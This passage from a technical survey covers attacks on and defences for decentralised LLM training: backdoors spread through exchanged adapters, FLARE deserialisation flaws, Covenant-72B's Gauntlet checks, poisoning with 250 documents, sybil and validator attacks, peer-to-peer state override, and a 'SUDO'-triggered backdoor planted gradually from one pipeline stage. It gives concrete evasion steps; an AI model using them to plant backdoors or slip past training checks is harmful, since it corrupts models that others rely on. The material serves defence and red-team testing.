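In some federations, members exchange adapters directly, without a coordinator. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 such members, one of them malicious. The attacker's backdoor made a model refuse any request containing a secret word. Honest members absorbed part of the backdoor when they averaged the adapters they received, then passed it on. The backdoor had little effect for twelve rounds, but by the end it worked up to 78% of the time in the worst-affected honest member's model.

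Their defence, called Chorus, has each member test the adapters it receives by prompting them:

1. The member picks an arbitrary word, such as "Placid". It writes a prompt with two ordinary questions and answers, then a question containing the word that gets a refusal, and finally a new question with the same word.
2. It counts how often the adapter copies the refusal. A backdoored adapter does this much more readily than a clean one, even though the word isn't the attacker's trigger.
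3. If the adapter refuses on more than 25% of the prompts, the member votes to reject it. All the members that received the adapter share their results, and the majority decides.

A second test checks whether the refusal text memorised by the attacker's adapter can be recovered. In the main setting, the first test alone missed 10% of the attacker's adapters and the second alone missed 8%, but together they missed none. Chorus cut the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, and rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. A detector that compared the adapters' parameters rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

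This is good evidence for testing behaviour as well as parameters, but it has limits. Both tests check for refusals, so a backdoor that inserts a malicious link or insecure code would need different tests. The defence also requires an honest majority in each neighbourhood, and members must be able to see each other's individual adapters, which secure aggregation would prevent. Research on such attacks is at an early stage, and *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes another defence, calls the impact of backdoors on federated fine-tuning "underexplored".

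### When a message runs code on another machine

An attacker who can break into the other members' computers doesn't need to poison anything. Federated software constantly exchanges models, settings and results. To send one, a program converts it into a string of bytes (serialisation), and the receiving program rebuilds the original from those bytes (deserialisation).

Pickle, a standard Python tool for converting objects to bytes and back, is dangerous with untrusted data because the bytes can contain an instruction to call a function. The receiving program calls that function while rebuilding the object, before anyone can inspect the contents. An attacker who controls one hospital could send such a message in place of an update, and the attacker's code would run with all the permissions of the receiving program. On the server, it might read every update and replace the global model. At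 another hospital, it might read the patient records directly instead of reconstructing them from updates.

NVIDIA FLARE, a widely used platform for federations of organisations, had this flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10. An attacker on the network needed no account to run code, read or change data, or shut the system down. The flaw affected all versions before 2.1.4. According to Ecosyste.ms' *NVFLARE unsafe deserialization due to Pickle*, NVIDIA fixed it by replacing Pickle with MessagePack, a more restricted format.

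A related flaw, also rated 9.8, was in the part of FLARE that manages digital identities. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) explains that versions before 2.1.2 used Pickle to transport the credentials of the certificate authority, which certifies members' identities. An attacker who took over the software could bypass even careful rules for admitting members.

Replacing Pickle did not end such flaws. In April 2026, NVIDIA disclosed one in FOBS, the format FLARE now uses for its messages. According to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, all versions before 2.7.2 are affected, and a malicious message might lead to code execution. Cybersecurity Help's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) rates the flaw as medium and reports no known public exploit as of early May. The attacker needs a low-privilege account, which is no great obstacle for an insider or someone who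 has hacked a member.

When members share software, an attacker's share of the membership can understate its power. One hospital among 50 is 2% of the members, but if it can run code on the server, it controls the whole federation. Robust aggregation can't help, because the attacker can switch it off. A trusted execution environment like the one in FeTS would still hide its memory from the server's operator, but it wouldn't remove vulnerabilities from the program it runs.

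### What a tester should try

Testers can start by giving someone playing a disgruntled employee the access and actual weight of the federation's largest member, since testing with an average member would understate the risk. This person should first change only the training data, then send crafted updates, as a hacker with full control of the machine could. A separate test should put the attacker in charge of the server.

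For a language model, the testers then have to test the model's behaviour. They can send it harmful requests after every few rounds and again after any repair, and score the answers in more than one way. In the experiment with Krum, text matching rated the model safe three times as often as the judge did. The testers should also plant backdoors with different triggers and outputs, and see whether the members' checks find them.

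Repeating the training with a different member left out each time can show where a change in behaviour comes from. This is practical with adapters, at least on a small scale. One run of Tao and colleagues' ten-member federation took about two and a half hours, so ten runs, each without a different member, would take roughly a day.

The software needs ordinary penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break in with the operator's permission. They should use an isolated copy of the federation and send malformed messages both from outside and with a member's valid credentials, because the 2026 flaw in FLARE required an account. If any of their code runs, they should check what it can reach, especially whether the training program can open records it doesn't need. They should also check the software version at every site, since an attacker may need only one hospital that hasn't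 installed an update.

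## Covenant-72B: pre-training with anonymous participants

Participants in the training of Covenant-72B didn't have to sign a contract or give their names. Covenant AI, the company behind the model, organised the training on Bittensor, a network that pays people for computing work in its own token, TAO. Bittensor keeps its records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The run began on 12 September 2025, according to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*. Anyone with the required hardware could compete for a place and earn tokens for useful updates.

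The participants did the pre-training, the first and longest stage in making a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. They used about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all from web pages. Earlier models trained over the internet, such as INTELLECT-1, were smaller and admitted only approved participants. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size from ordinary data centres:

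| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

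These are good results for a model trained by anonymous participants, but Llama 2 dates from 2023. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it is perhaps a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU appeared only at the end. For the last 90 of about 6,190 rounds, which used 1.3% of the tokens, the organisers switched to a better mix of text, and the score rose from 62.5% to 67.1%. Those rounds would also have been a good time to attack, because almost no honest pre-training followed that could repair the damage.

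### One round, from training to averaging

1. Each participant starts from the current global model and takes 30 training steps on text that the system has assigned to it. Each step uses 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, so a round covers about 11.8 million tokens per participant. This takes 20 minutes.
2. The participant compresses the resulting update. The program divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096, keeps the 64 largest changes in each block and rounds them to two bits.
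3. The participant uploads the compressed update to its own online storage, which everyone on the network can read.
4. A validator scores some of the updates, selects at most 20 and publishes the list.
5. Every participant downloads the selected updates, averages them with equal weight and applies the result, so all of them hold the same new global model.

The participant saves most of what it leaves out for later rounds. If Δ is the new change and e is the remainder from earlier rounds, the participant sends

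S = Q(top-64(0.95e + Δ)),

where Q is the rounding, and keeps 0.95e + Δ − S as the new remainder. Each number it sends takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, which is 146 times less. Exchanging updates took only about 70 seconds per round, and at that pace 6,190 rounds take about three months.

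### The checks in Gauntlet

The validator's scoring system is called Gauntlet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* introduced it with a run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model, and the formulas below come from that run. Covenant-72B used the same main checks with some changes.

The most important check measures whether an update makes the model better at predicting text. The validator takes a small batch of random text D from the training data and computes

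gain = L(G, D) − L(G + βΔ, D),

where L is the model's average loss, G is the global model and β scales the update down, because a single participant's update is noisier than the average of many. If the loss falls from 2.300 to 2.297, the gain is +0.003. If a participant reverses its honest update and the loss rises to 2.304, the gain is −0.004. This check works against random noise, reversed updates and most other untargeted attacks.

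It has two gaps, though. First, a harmful update may not be scored at all. Lidin and colleagues don't say how many updates the validator scored in each round. If it scored only five, as in the earlier run, and picked them at random from about 24 submissions, an attack lasting three rounds would have had a 50% chance of escaping the check. Second, a bad gain takes time to have an effect, because it only lowers a long-running rating. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a single harmful update can get into the average before the participant loses its place.

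The rating comes from OpenSkill, a system similar to chess ratings that also works for games with more than two players. Gains vary widely between rounds even for the same participant, so the validator ranks the participants it scores in each round and updates their ratings from their positions. A participant can't qualify through one lucky round, and an attacker has to do some useful work first.

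To catch copied updates, the validator also compares the gain on a participant's assigned text with the gain on random text. This works against someone who submits the same update under two identities too. The validator records only which gain was larger:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(gain on assigned text − gain on random text)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the score μ changes. A participant who trained on the assigned text gets +1 nearly every time, so μ moves towards 1. A copied update was fitted to somebody else's text, so it gets +1 and −1 about equally often and μ stays near zero. The final score is μ times the rating, so a copier scores close to zero however good the copied update is. Memorising the assigned text doesn't produce a high score either, because the rating depends on the gain on random text.

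The quick checks take so little computation that the validator can run them on many more participants. They test whether the update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the participant is still working on the current global model. For the second test, the participant sends two numbers from each of the model's parameter tables, and the validator compares them with its own. In the earlier run, each failure multiplied μ by 0.75, so five in a row cut it to 24% of its value. These checks remove participants who have switched off their machines or whose copy of the model is out of date, but a deliberate attacker can easily pass them by keeping a correct copy.

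Finally, the system scales updates relative to their median norm before averaging them. If five updates have norms of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, the last shrinks to about 1. This stops model replacement. An average round has 17 updates, so each participant has about 6% of the weight. That is roughly 600 times the production study's ceiling for crafted updates from phones.

### Documented attempts to cheat

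People attacked the project before the 72-billion-parameter run. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the project, reports that someone disrupted the whole system one Christmas Day by sending updates with very large values. The developers worked for 48 hours to fix the problem and then strengthened their defences.

The guide also describes participants who copied others' updates, and some who earned a good rating, then switched off their machines but kept receiving rewards. The second trick was possible because ratings persist, but the quick checks and repeated scoring limit how long it works.

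Some deviations from the rules helped the model. Covenant AI let participants improve their training code and process more text in the time available, so it could only estimate how many tokens they had used. When participants became faster, the organisers usually noticed and shortened the training period. But this freedom makes cheating harder to identify, because an unusual update may come from someone who found a better way to train.

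After the run, Covenant AI started a contest called Crusades, in which participants submitted code for training models more efficiently. They "broke" the first version within a day, according to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, and the company had to replace it. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* puts the top participant's earnings at roughly $5,000 a day, so participants had a strong financial incentive to find loopholes. It adds that the organisers could withhold all rewards if they detected gaming. Crusades validators ran the submitted code on their own machines. Unless they isolated it properly, a participant could have attacked a validator much as a malicious message could attack a server running NVIDIA FLARE.

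### A backdoor that barely changes the average loss

Most of this cheating was for money, and Gauntlet is fairly well designed to make it unprofitable. But an attacker who wants to insert a backdoor can do all the useful work and collect the rewards as well.

If a trigger phrase occurs in one passage in a million, and the backdoor raises the loss on that passage by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005, far less than a gain of 0.003. The validator's small batch probably won't contain the trigger. The attacker can also test an update before uploading it, since the global model, the training data and the scoring code are all public.

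*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* lists undetected malicious behaviour among the remaining risks. In its simulations, the rating distinguished between an ordinary participant, one that trained on twice as much text and one that had fallen three rounds behind, but none of them was trying to harm the model. Lidin and colleagues report no tests with deliberate attackers for Covenant-72B, and no search for backdoors in the finished model. The number of unused submissions doesn't show whether any attackers were caught, because it doesn't separate them from people with slow or faulty machines.

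### What 250 documents can do

A study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute gives a reason to think that one attacker among 17 could affect a model of this size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models got proportionally more text. To teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, the researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each consisting of a piece of normal text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

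To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, so it is high for gibberish. An increase of 50 counted as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data.

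Smaller experiments gave similar results for other backdoors. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests only when they contained the trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, and the model still behaved normally without the trigger.

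Souly and colleagues trained each model without separate participants, so applying their result to Covenant-72B is an inference. Their 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 3.6% of what one Covenant participant processes in a single round, so a participant could add them to its assigned text and otherwise train normally. Averaging that participant's update with 16 others would dilute the documents' effect, but ordinary training also averages each document's gradient with those of all the others in the batch.

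The attacker would probably do better to spread the documents over many rounds. In the language-switching experiment, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned text to learn the backdoor. Spreading the documents out would also make each update look more normal.

The attacker could instead write the update directly, which can do at least as much damage as poisoning the data. In Biswas and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, one member's adapters were enough to plant a backdoor in the models of members who had never trained on a poisoned example.

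An attacker might need more than 250 documents. Covenant-72B has more than five times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, and its participants send only 1.6% of their parameter changes in each round. This compression might remove some of a backdoor, though the participant keeps the remainder and may send it later. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Covenant AI also fine-tuned the finished model on about 14.8 billion tokens, mostly conversations and worked examples, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this kind of training. A 6% share is still no reason to skip the test, although none of this is evidence that Covenant-72B has a backdoor.

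An attacker might not need to join the run to poison its training data. Most of the text came from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. The organisers then prepared the text and stored it online for participants to download, so someone who broke into that storage could have poisoned everybody's data at once. Gauntlet would not help in either case, because the validator would be checking honest participants who had trained on the text they were supposed to use.

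### Checking the training itself

A validator could look for backdoors by repeating a participant's work. *PoTS* (2025) proposes a version that needs less computation, in which an auditor checks each training step and compares the difference with the normal variation between honest runs. It focuses on the model's last layers, which are particularly sensitive to backdoors. This could work better than measuring the average loss. *SENTINEL* (2026), a checking method for another kind of decentralised training, caught attacks more often when they raised the loss a lot, but weaker attacks could go undetected.

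Full spot checks would be feasible. An auditor with the same hardware as a participant could repeat all of one randomly chosen participant's work in each round. If one of 17 participants attacked in every round, the auditor would have about a 50% chance of picking the attacker within 11 rounds, or roughly four hours.

Auditing would be difficult because Gauntlet deliberately lets participants train in their own way, so one with better code would produce a different result from the one the auditor expected. An attacker could also claim that a strange number in its update was a remainder from an earlier round, and the auditor couldn't check this unless participants also published their remainders. For stronger security, Covenant AI would have had to give up some of the competition it wanted.

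### Several identities and one owner

The total of at least 70 participants is a count of identities on the blockchain. One person can own several identities, so there could be fewer than 70 separate people.

The reward formula in the earlier run discourages this. It gives each participant a share of the rewards equal to

(score − lowest score)² / sum of the same quantity for all participants.

Suppose someone can run either one strong participant that scores 10 points above the lowest score, or ten weak ones that each score 1 point above it. The strong participant gets 10² = 100 parts of the reward, while the weak ones get 1² = 1 part each, or 10 in total. People can therefore earn more by combining their machines into one participant.

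An attacker who wants influence has the opposite incentive. Every selected update has equal weight in the average, so three identities have three times the influence of one, as long as each performs well enough to be selected. The validator could select up to 20 updates per round but selected 16.9 on average, so three more identities could have joined a typical round without displacing anybody, and together they would have had 15% of the weight.

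The main obstacle to a large attack is the cost of hardware. Unlike an emulated phone, each identity in Covenant-72B had to train on its own assigned text fast enough to compete, which took about eight B200 chips. A company or government with a data centre could still afford a large attack. Learn Bittensor says that this kind of training tolerates only about 5–7.5% bad contributions, but doesn't explain the figure. If the figure is right, a single attacker is already close to the limit.

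Copying could reduce the amount of training an attacker has to do. The check on assigned text records only whether the gain there was larger than on random text, not by how much. An attacker could therefore copy a good update, train briefly on the assigned text and combine the two. If the copied part improves both scores by 0.0030 and the extra training adds 0.0004 on assigned text and 0.0001 on random text, the attacker gets +1. Noise in the small batches would sometimes reverse the result, so this might fail in practice. The attacker would also need another participant to upload early enough for the update to be copied, and honest participants could prevent that by waiting until just before the deadline.

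### The validator and the people who run the network

A corrupt validator would be more dangerous than a few extra participants. Bittensor has several validators and combines their scores to decide payments. But in the original Gauntlet design, the validator with the most tokens at stake also chooses which updates enter the average and supplies the saved copy of the model that newcomers download. If corrupt, it could repeatedly choose an accomplice's updates or give newcomers an altered model.

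Covenant AI reports that the validator sometimes ran out of memory and crashed during the 72-billion-parameter run. These accidental crashes could leave participants working on different versions of the model.

A large stake gives a validator something to lose, but it doesn't show that the validator is honest or competent. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of data and found that stake strongly predicted earnings, while performance had only a weak effect. This suggests that someone with enough money could buy a powerful position, although the result covers all of Bittensor's projects and so isn't direct evidence about Gauntlet.

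Outsiders can catch some kinds of cheating because the updates are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can rescore the updates, check whether the validator chose badly, and recompute the global model from an earlier copy. Phone users can't check a server this way when their updates are secret. Even with public updates, outsiders would have trouble spotting a validator that chose an accomplice's update if it scored well but hid a backdoor.

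The people who maintain the blockchain also have power. Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, soon after announcing the finished model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that the company's founder, Sam Dare, said the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that manages upgrades, and accused him of suspending payments to the company's projects. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Dare's reported complaints didn't include tampering with the model, but if one person could change the network's software alone, that person could also change how the network selects model updates.

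Accounts differ on what happened next. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that participants restarted the project from its public code and planned a much larger model. TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer* reports that Steeves rebuilt the project from scratch within four days under the name Teutonic.

In Teutonic, participants now submit whole models instead of updates to be averaged. The participant whose model has the lowest loss on 10,000 samples receives all the rewards until somebody submits a better model. This removes the problem of choosing which updates to combine, but the winner now supplies the entire model instead of 6% of an average. If validators check only the loss, an attacker with enough computing power could win with a backdoored model.

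### Attacks to try on a smaller copy

Testers could run a private copy of the Covenant system with a model of about a billion parameters, the size of the first Gauntlet run. One tester would join as an ordinary participant and follow the normal training procedure, but mix poisoned documents into the training data over many rounds. The organisers should not help this participant pass the checks, because the test is meant to find out whether it can earn and keep a place. The testers can then repeat the attack with two and four identities, and with updates they craft directly instead of producing them by training.

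Testers should measure the backdoor's success rate every few rounds, after the final training stage on better text, and again after fine-tuning. A run in which the attacker joins only for that final stage would show whether the organisers need stricter admission near the end. Another tester should take over the main validator, select an accomplice's updates and give a newcomer an altered model. If no other participant or validator notices, publishing all the updates provides much less protection than it could.

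## Training without a central server: peer-to-peer networks, split models and shared reinforcement learning

Covenant-72B had no central server, but every participant still held the whole model, and a validator chose the updates that everyone averaged. Some systems decentralise further. Clients in a peer-to-peer network average their models only with their neighbours. In pipeline training, each participant holds only some of the model's layers. In shared reinforcement learning, participants send each other written answers, and each computes its own updates from them.

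### Surrounding one client in a peer-to-peer network

In peer-to-peer training, also called gossip learning, the clients' models gradually become the same. Until then, each model depends mostly on the few clients nearest to it in the network, so an attacker's position can matter more than the share of clients that are attackers.

Suppose 100 clients form a grid whose edges wrap around, so each client has four neighbours. Each client averages five models, including its own. Three clients are malicious, and all three are neighbours of the same honest client. For one parameter, honest clients have 1.0 and the attackers send 5.0. The table compares the result at that honest client with what a server would get from all 100. The trimmed mean drops the three highest and three lowest values on the server, and the single highest and lowest at the client.

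| Rule | Server with 100 clients | Client with three malicious neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.12 | 3.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 3.67 |

The attackers make up 3% of the network but 60% of this client's average, so the robust rules do worse than the plain mean. The client then passes its corrupted model to its honest neighbour. Biswas and colleagues saw honest members spread a backdoor this way when they exchanged adapters.

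If the organiser placed the three attackers at random, they would have about a 0.25% chance of surrounding any client like this. With 20 randomly placed attackers, about two honest clients would have at least three malicious neighbours. But in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) point out that users of these systems can generally choose their neighbours, so attackers can gather around a target.

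Against a plain average, one malicious neighbour is enough if it can see the other models that go into the average. Pasquini and colleagues call this a state-override attack. If the target averages k models and the attacker wants the result to be T, the attacker sends

kT − (sum of the other k − 1 models).

If the target's value for a parameter is 2.0, its other neighbour sends 2.2 and the attacker wants the average of all three to be 5.0, the attacker sends 3 × 5.0 − (2.0 + 2.2) = 10.8. The attacker can read the honest models here, whereas model replacement against a server relies on a guess about the honest updates. To do this, it has to be connected to all of the target's neighbours and send its model last, although it can instead use their models from the previous round, which works about as well. A clipping rule designed for peer-to-peer networks hampered the attack but didn't fully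 prevent it.

### Privacy without a server

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether removing the server improves privacy, as supporters of peer-to-peer training often say. They had one client try to work out which pictures its neighbours had trained on, in networks that included a 36-client grid and a 32-person social network. Until the models converged, this attacker could do better than an attacking client in a federation with a server.

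Clients in a sparse network leak information because each model mostly reflects its owner's data. In a chain of clients, for example, the fifth client's update reaches the first client after four averaging steps, three over three models and one over two, which leave it with 1/54 of its original weight. A denser network mixes the models better, but each client then sees more of them. An attacker connected to all of a target's neighbours can calculate the average from which the target started. Subtracting that average from the target's next model gives the target's gradient, which the attacker can invert as a curious server would. Pasquini and colleagues used this method to reconstruct pictures from a batch of 16, and from a batch of 64 after using state override to give the target a model that leaks more.

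Secure aggregation can hide individual models from neighbours, but two cooperating attackers can get around it. If one attacker's sum covers clients A, B and C and the other's covers only B and C, the difference between the sums is A's model.

Removing the central server can help people who mainly fear its operator, as long as attackers can't choose whom they connect to. In federated learning, the operator can see every client's update unless cryptography hides it, while in peer-to-peer training an attacker with four assigned neighbours receives four models. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that peer-to-peer training has no security advantage over federated learning, which is probably too strong as a general rule.

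*Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (Touat, Nicolas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ji and colleagues also dispute the conclusion, having found federations with a server more vulnerable. Both sides had mainly studied fixed networks, so Touat and colleagues let clients swap neighbours during training. Swapping clearly reduced leakage when each client had only two neighbours, because the models mixed better, but made little difference in well-connected networks. Leakage was also lower when each client collected several models, merged them all at once and sent the result to every neighbour, rather than exchanging with one neighbour at a time as usual, but this took more communication.

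The attacker in these tests could read every client's model but always followed the protocol, so the results don't show whether swapping neighbours would stop state override. Pasquini and colleagues' method of recovering gradients needs only two consecutive rounds of contact. Better mixing would presumably also spread a poisoned model faster.

Using noise to protect privacy is harder without a server. *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning* (2025) explains that clients expose their intermediate models and have no trusted party to combine them, so each client must add enough noise to protect itself. Earlier methods for calculating how much one client learns about another gave bounds that grew excessively with the number of training rounds.

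### Why pipeline training needs different checks

If a model is too large for any one participant's machine, participants can split it into stages, each with a few consecutive layers. A participant receives numbers called activations from the previous stage, runs them through its own layers and passes on the result. After the last stage calculates the error, gradients travel back through the stages, and each participant uses them to update its layers. Several participants usually hold copies of the same stage and process different text.

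No participant submits an update to the whole model, so a validator can't score one as Gauntlet does. Robust aggregation rules can still protect the averaging between copies of a stage, but not the traffic from one stage to the next. Each stage needs the output the previous stage computed for that particular text, so a median over different texts would be useless.

Errors also spread down the pipeline. Suppose stage 1 sends 3, stage 2 should double it and stage 3 should add 1. If stage 2 sends −6 instead of 6, stage 3 returns −5 instead of 7. Someone who checked only stage 3's output would blame the honest participant running it.

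### SENTINEL's verifier nodes

Repeating every calculation on a second machine would expose such an attacker but halve the speed of training. *SENTINEL* proposes a cheaper check, in which trusted verifier nodes sit between the stages and inspect everything that passes. For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average of the activations:

m_t = 0.9 m_{t−1} + 0.1 × (average of the activations at step t)

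It keeps a similar average for gradients. It then measures how far each participant's numbers are from the running average in four ways, including the share of values with the opposite sign.

The verifier bases its limits on recent distances. If the middle half of them lies between 0.18 and 0.22, with a median of 0.20, the spread is 0.04. With the conventional multiplier of 1.5, the verifier flags any distance more than 0.06 from the median. It adjusts the multiplier during training to keep false alarms rare. A participant is banned after five violations or a single extreme one, and 100 clean steps cancel one violation. When a verifier flags a participant, it also warns the verifiers further along, so that they don't blame honest participants for processing bad input.

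The main experiments trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 machines, arranged as 16 stages with eight copies of each. Two of the eight participants in each stage were malicious. The F1 score in the table combines the share of bans that applied to attackers with the share of attackers banned. A perfect score is 100. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

| What the attackers sent | F1 | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
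|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros instead of activations | 100 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94.1 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations with added noise | 88.0 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients altered as in A Little Is Enough | 88.4 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients with every sign reversed | 0 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 0 | 3.99 | 3.98 |

The verifiers caught the attacks that would have wrecked the model, but missed every attacker who reversed or flipped gradients. The undetected attacks raised loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which increases perplexity by about 19%. *SENTINEL* describes this damage as limited, but it is a substantial drop in quality for a language model.

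Detection was less reliable in some larger runs. With 256 participants, the verifiers banned only 26% of the attackers who added noise to activations. With a model of 1.2 billion parameters, they banned none. When attackers used delayed activations against that model, five of every eight bans hit honest participants. The final loss in these runs was at most 0.1 above the loss under attacks that the verifiers caught completely. Even so, the detection results don't fit the paper's claim of F1 scores consistently above 90%.

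The paper also tests an attacker who knows the method, tracks the same running average and drifts away from it. The verifiers caught this attacker every time. But without verification, the drift was strong enough to double the loss, so a slower drift would have been a harder test.

SENTINEL depends on honest verifiers, honest first and last stages, and an initial period with only honest participants. It also requires attackers to make up less than half of every stage, so local majorities are again a problem. If an organiser randomly assigned 32 attackers and 96 honest participants to 16 stages of eight, attackers would fill at least half of one or more stages about 84% of the time. The main experiments avoided this by putting exactly two attackers in each stage.

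More copies of each stage reduce this risk. For p stages with d copies each, *SENTINEL* proves that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of attackers is at most

dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε)).

With 16 stages, 100 copies and ε = 0.01, the formula allows about 31% of participants to be malicious. With eight copies, the result is negative, so it provides no guarantee.

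### A backdoor from a single stage

The attacks in *SENTINEL* try to disrupt training, and the paper leaves backdoors for others to address. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planted one from the second of four stages. The model was a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which the participants were fine-tuning on conversations about finance. The attacker held four layers and couldn't read the prompts or the model's answers. The attack works as follows:

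1. Before the shared training starts, the attacker takes the public base model and retrains only its own four layers. They learn to make the model answer harmful requests that end with the word "SUDO" and refuse the others.
2. It subtracts the original layers from the retrained ones. The difference, D, is the change that creates the backdoor.
3. During the shared training, it adds 0.1D to its layers every 25 steps, and has added the whole of D after about 250 steps.

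The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with 20% for a model trained without the attack. The loss on financial text barely changed. After additional safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of requests. Adding all of D at the start was less effective, because the safety training then erased the backdoor.

Ersoy and colleagues tested one small model with a single participant in each stage. If eight participants held copies of a stage and averaged them, each addition would shrink to an eighth of its size unless the attacker scaled it up. The attacker also needs to know which layers it will hold, or to prepare a version of D for every stage. Ersoy and colleagues didn't test any defences. SENTINEL's verifiers might detect the change in activations, but a gradual change is harder to distinguish from normal training.

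### Admission to Agora

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline training run that was open to the public. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics chips, helped train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Pluralis Research, the company behind both Agora and SENTINEL, divided the model into seven stages and ran the first and last itself, so outsiders could join only the middle five.

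An admission service can check whether a newcomer's machine and connection are fast enough, whether the machine runs an unmodified copy of the official software, whether other participants can reach it, and who owns it. Each admitted machine receives a signed credential that contains its public key and an expiry time. Two machines can then authenticate each other without contacting the service. Each checks the signature on the other's credential and verifies that the other holds the matching private key. The operator removes a participant by declining to renew its credential.

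These checks can keep out strangers and machines that are too slow, but they can't show what a participant does after joining. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator has no privileged way to confirm that an admitted machine is doing its work. Someone with full control of a computer might also defeat the software check by presenting the official program at admission and running a modified one later, unless secure hardware prevents it.

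Agora's design limits what such a person could do. Copies of a stage average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, and only Pluralis machines calculate the averages. A newcomer with out-of-date parameters spends 500 steps catching up before its own parameters count towards the averages. After that, the system weights each participant by the number of training samples it has processed since the last average, and participants tally their own samples. A modified program might therefore exaggerate this number, as client A did when it claimed 9,100 examples. The averaging algorithm excludes participants who respond too slowly but has no step for rejecting unusual parameters.

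Some other safeguards run on the participant's own machine. For example, the software shuts itself down if it fails two of three averaging rounds. This removes faulty machines, but an attacker could delete the rule.

No outsider in Agora should hold the complete model. However, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that an attacker in this kind of system could keep rejoining under new identities until it had collected every stage. They propose regularly transforming the parameters so that stages from different times don't fit together. But if a system keeps its model secret, outsiders can't test the whole model for backdoors, as they could with Covenant-72B.

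### Correct answers with poisoned working

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its good answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them, for instance with 1 for a correct final number and 0 otherwise. The method then compares each reward r with the others for the same question:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation

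If 3 of 12 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes each word of a correct answer more likely and each word of a wrong answer less likely.

Participants can easily share the work of reinforcement learning because the answers are short pieces of text. Each participant collects everyone's answers, scores them and updates its own copy of the model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit the scoring. The attacker submits a correct arithmetic solution that begins with "All hail to the thief". The solution earns the full reward, so the honest participants' models learn the phrase along with the arithmetic.

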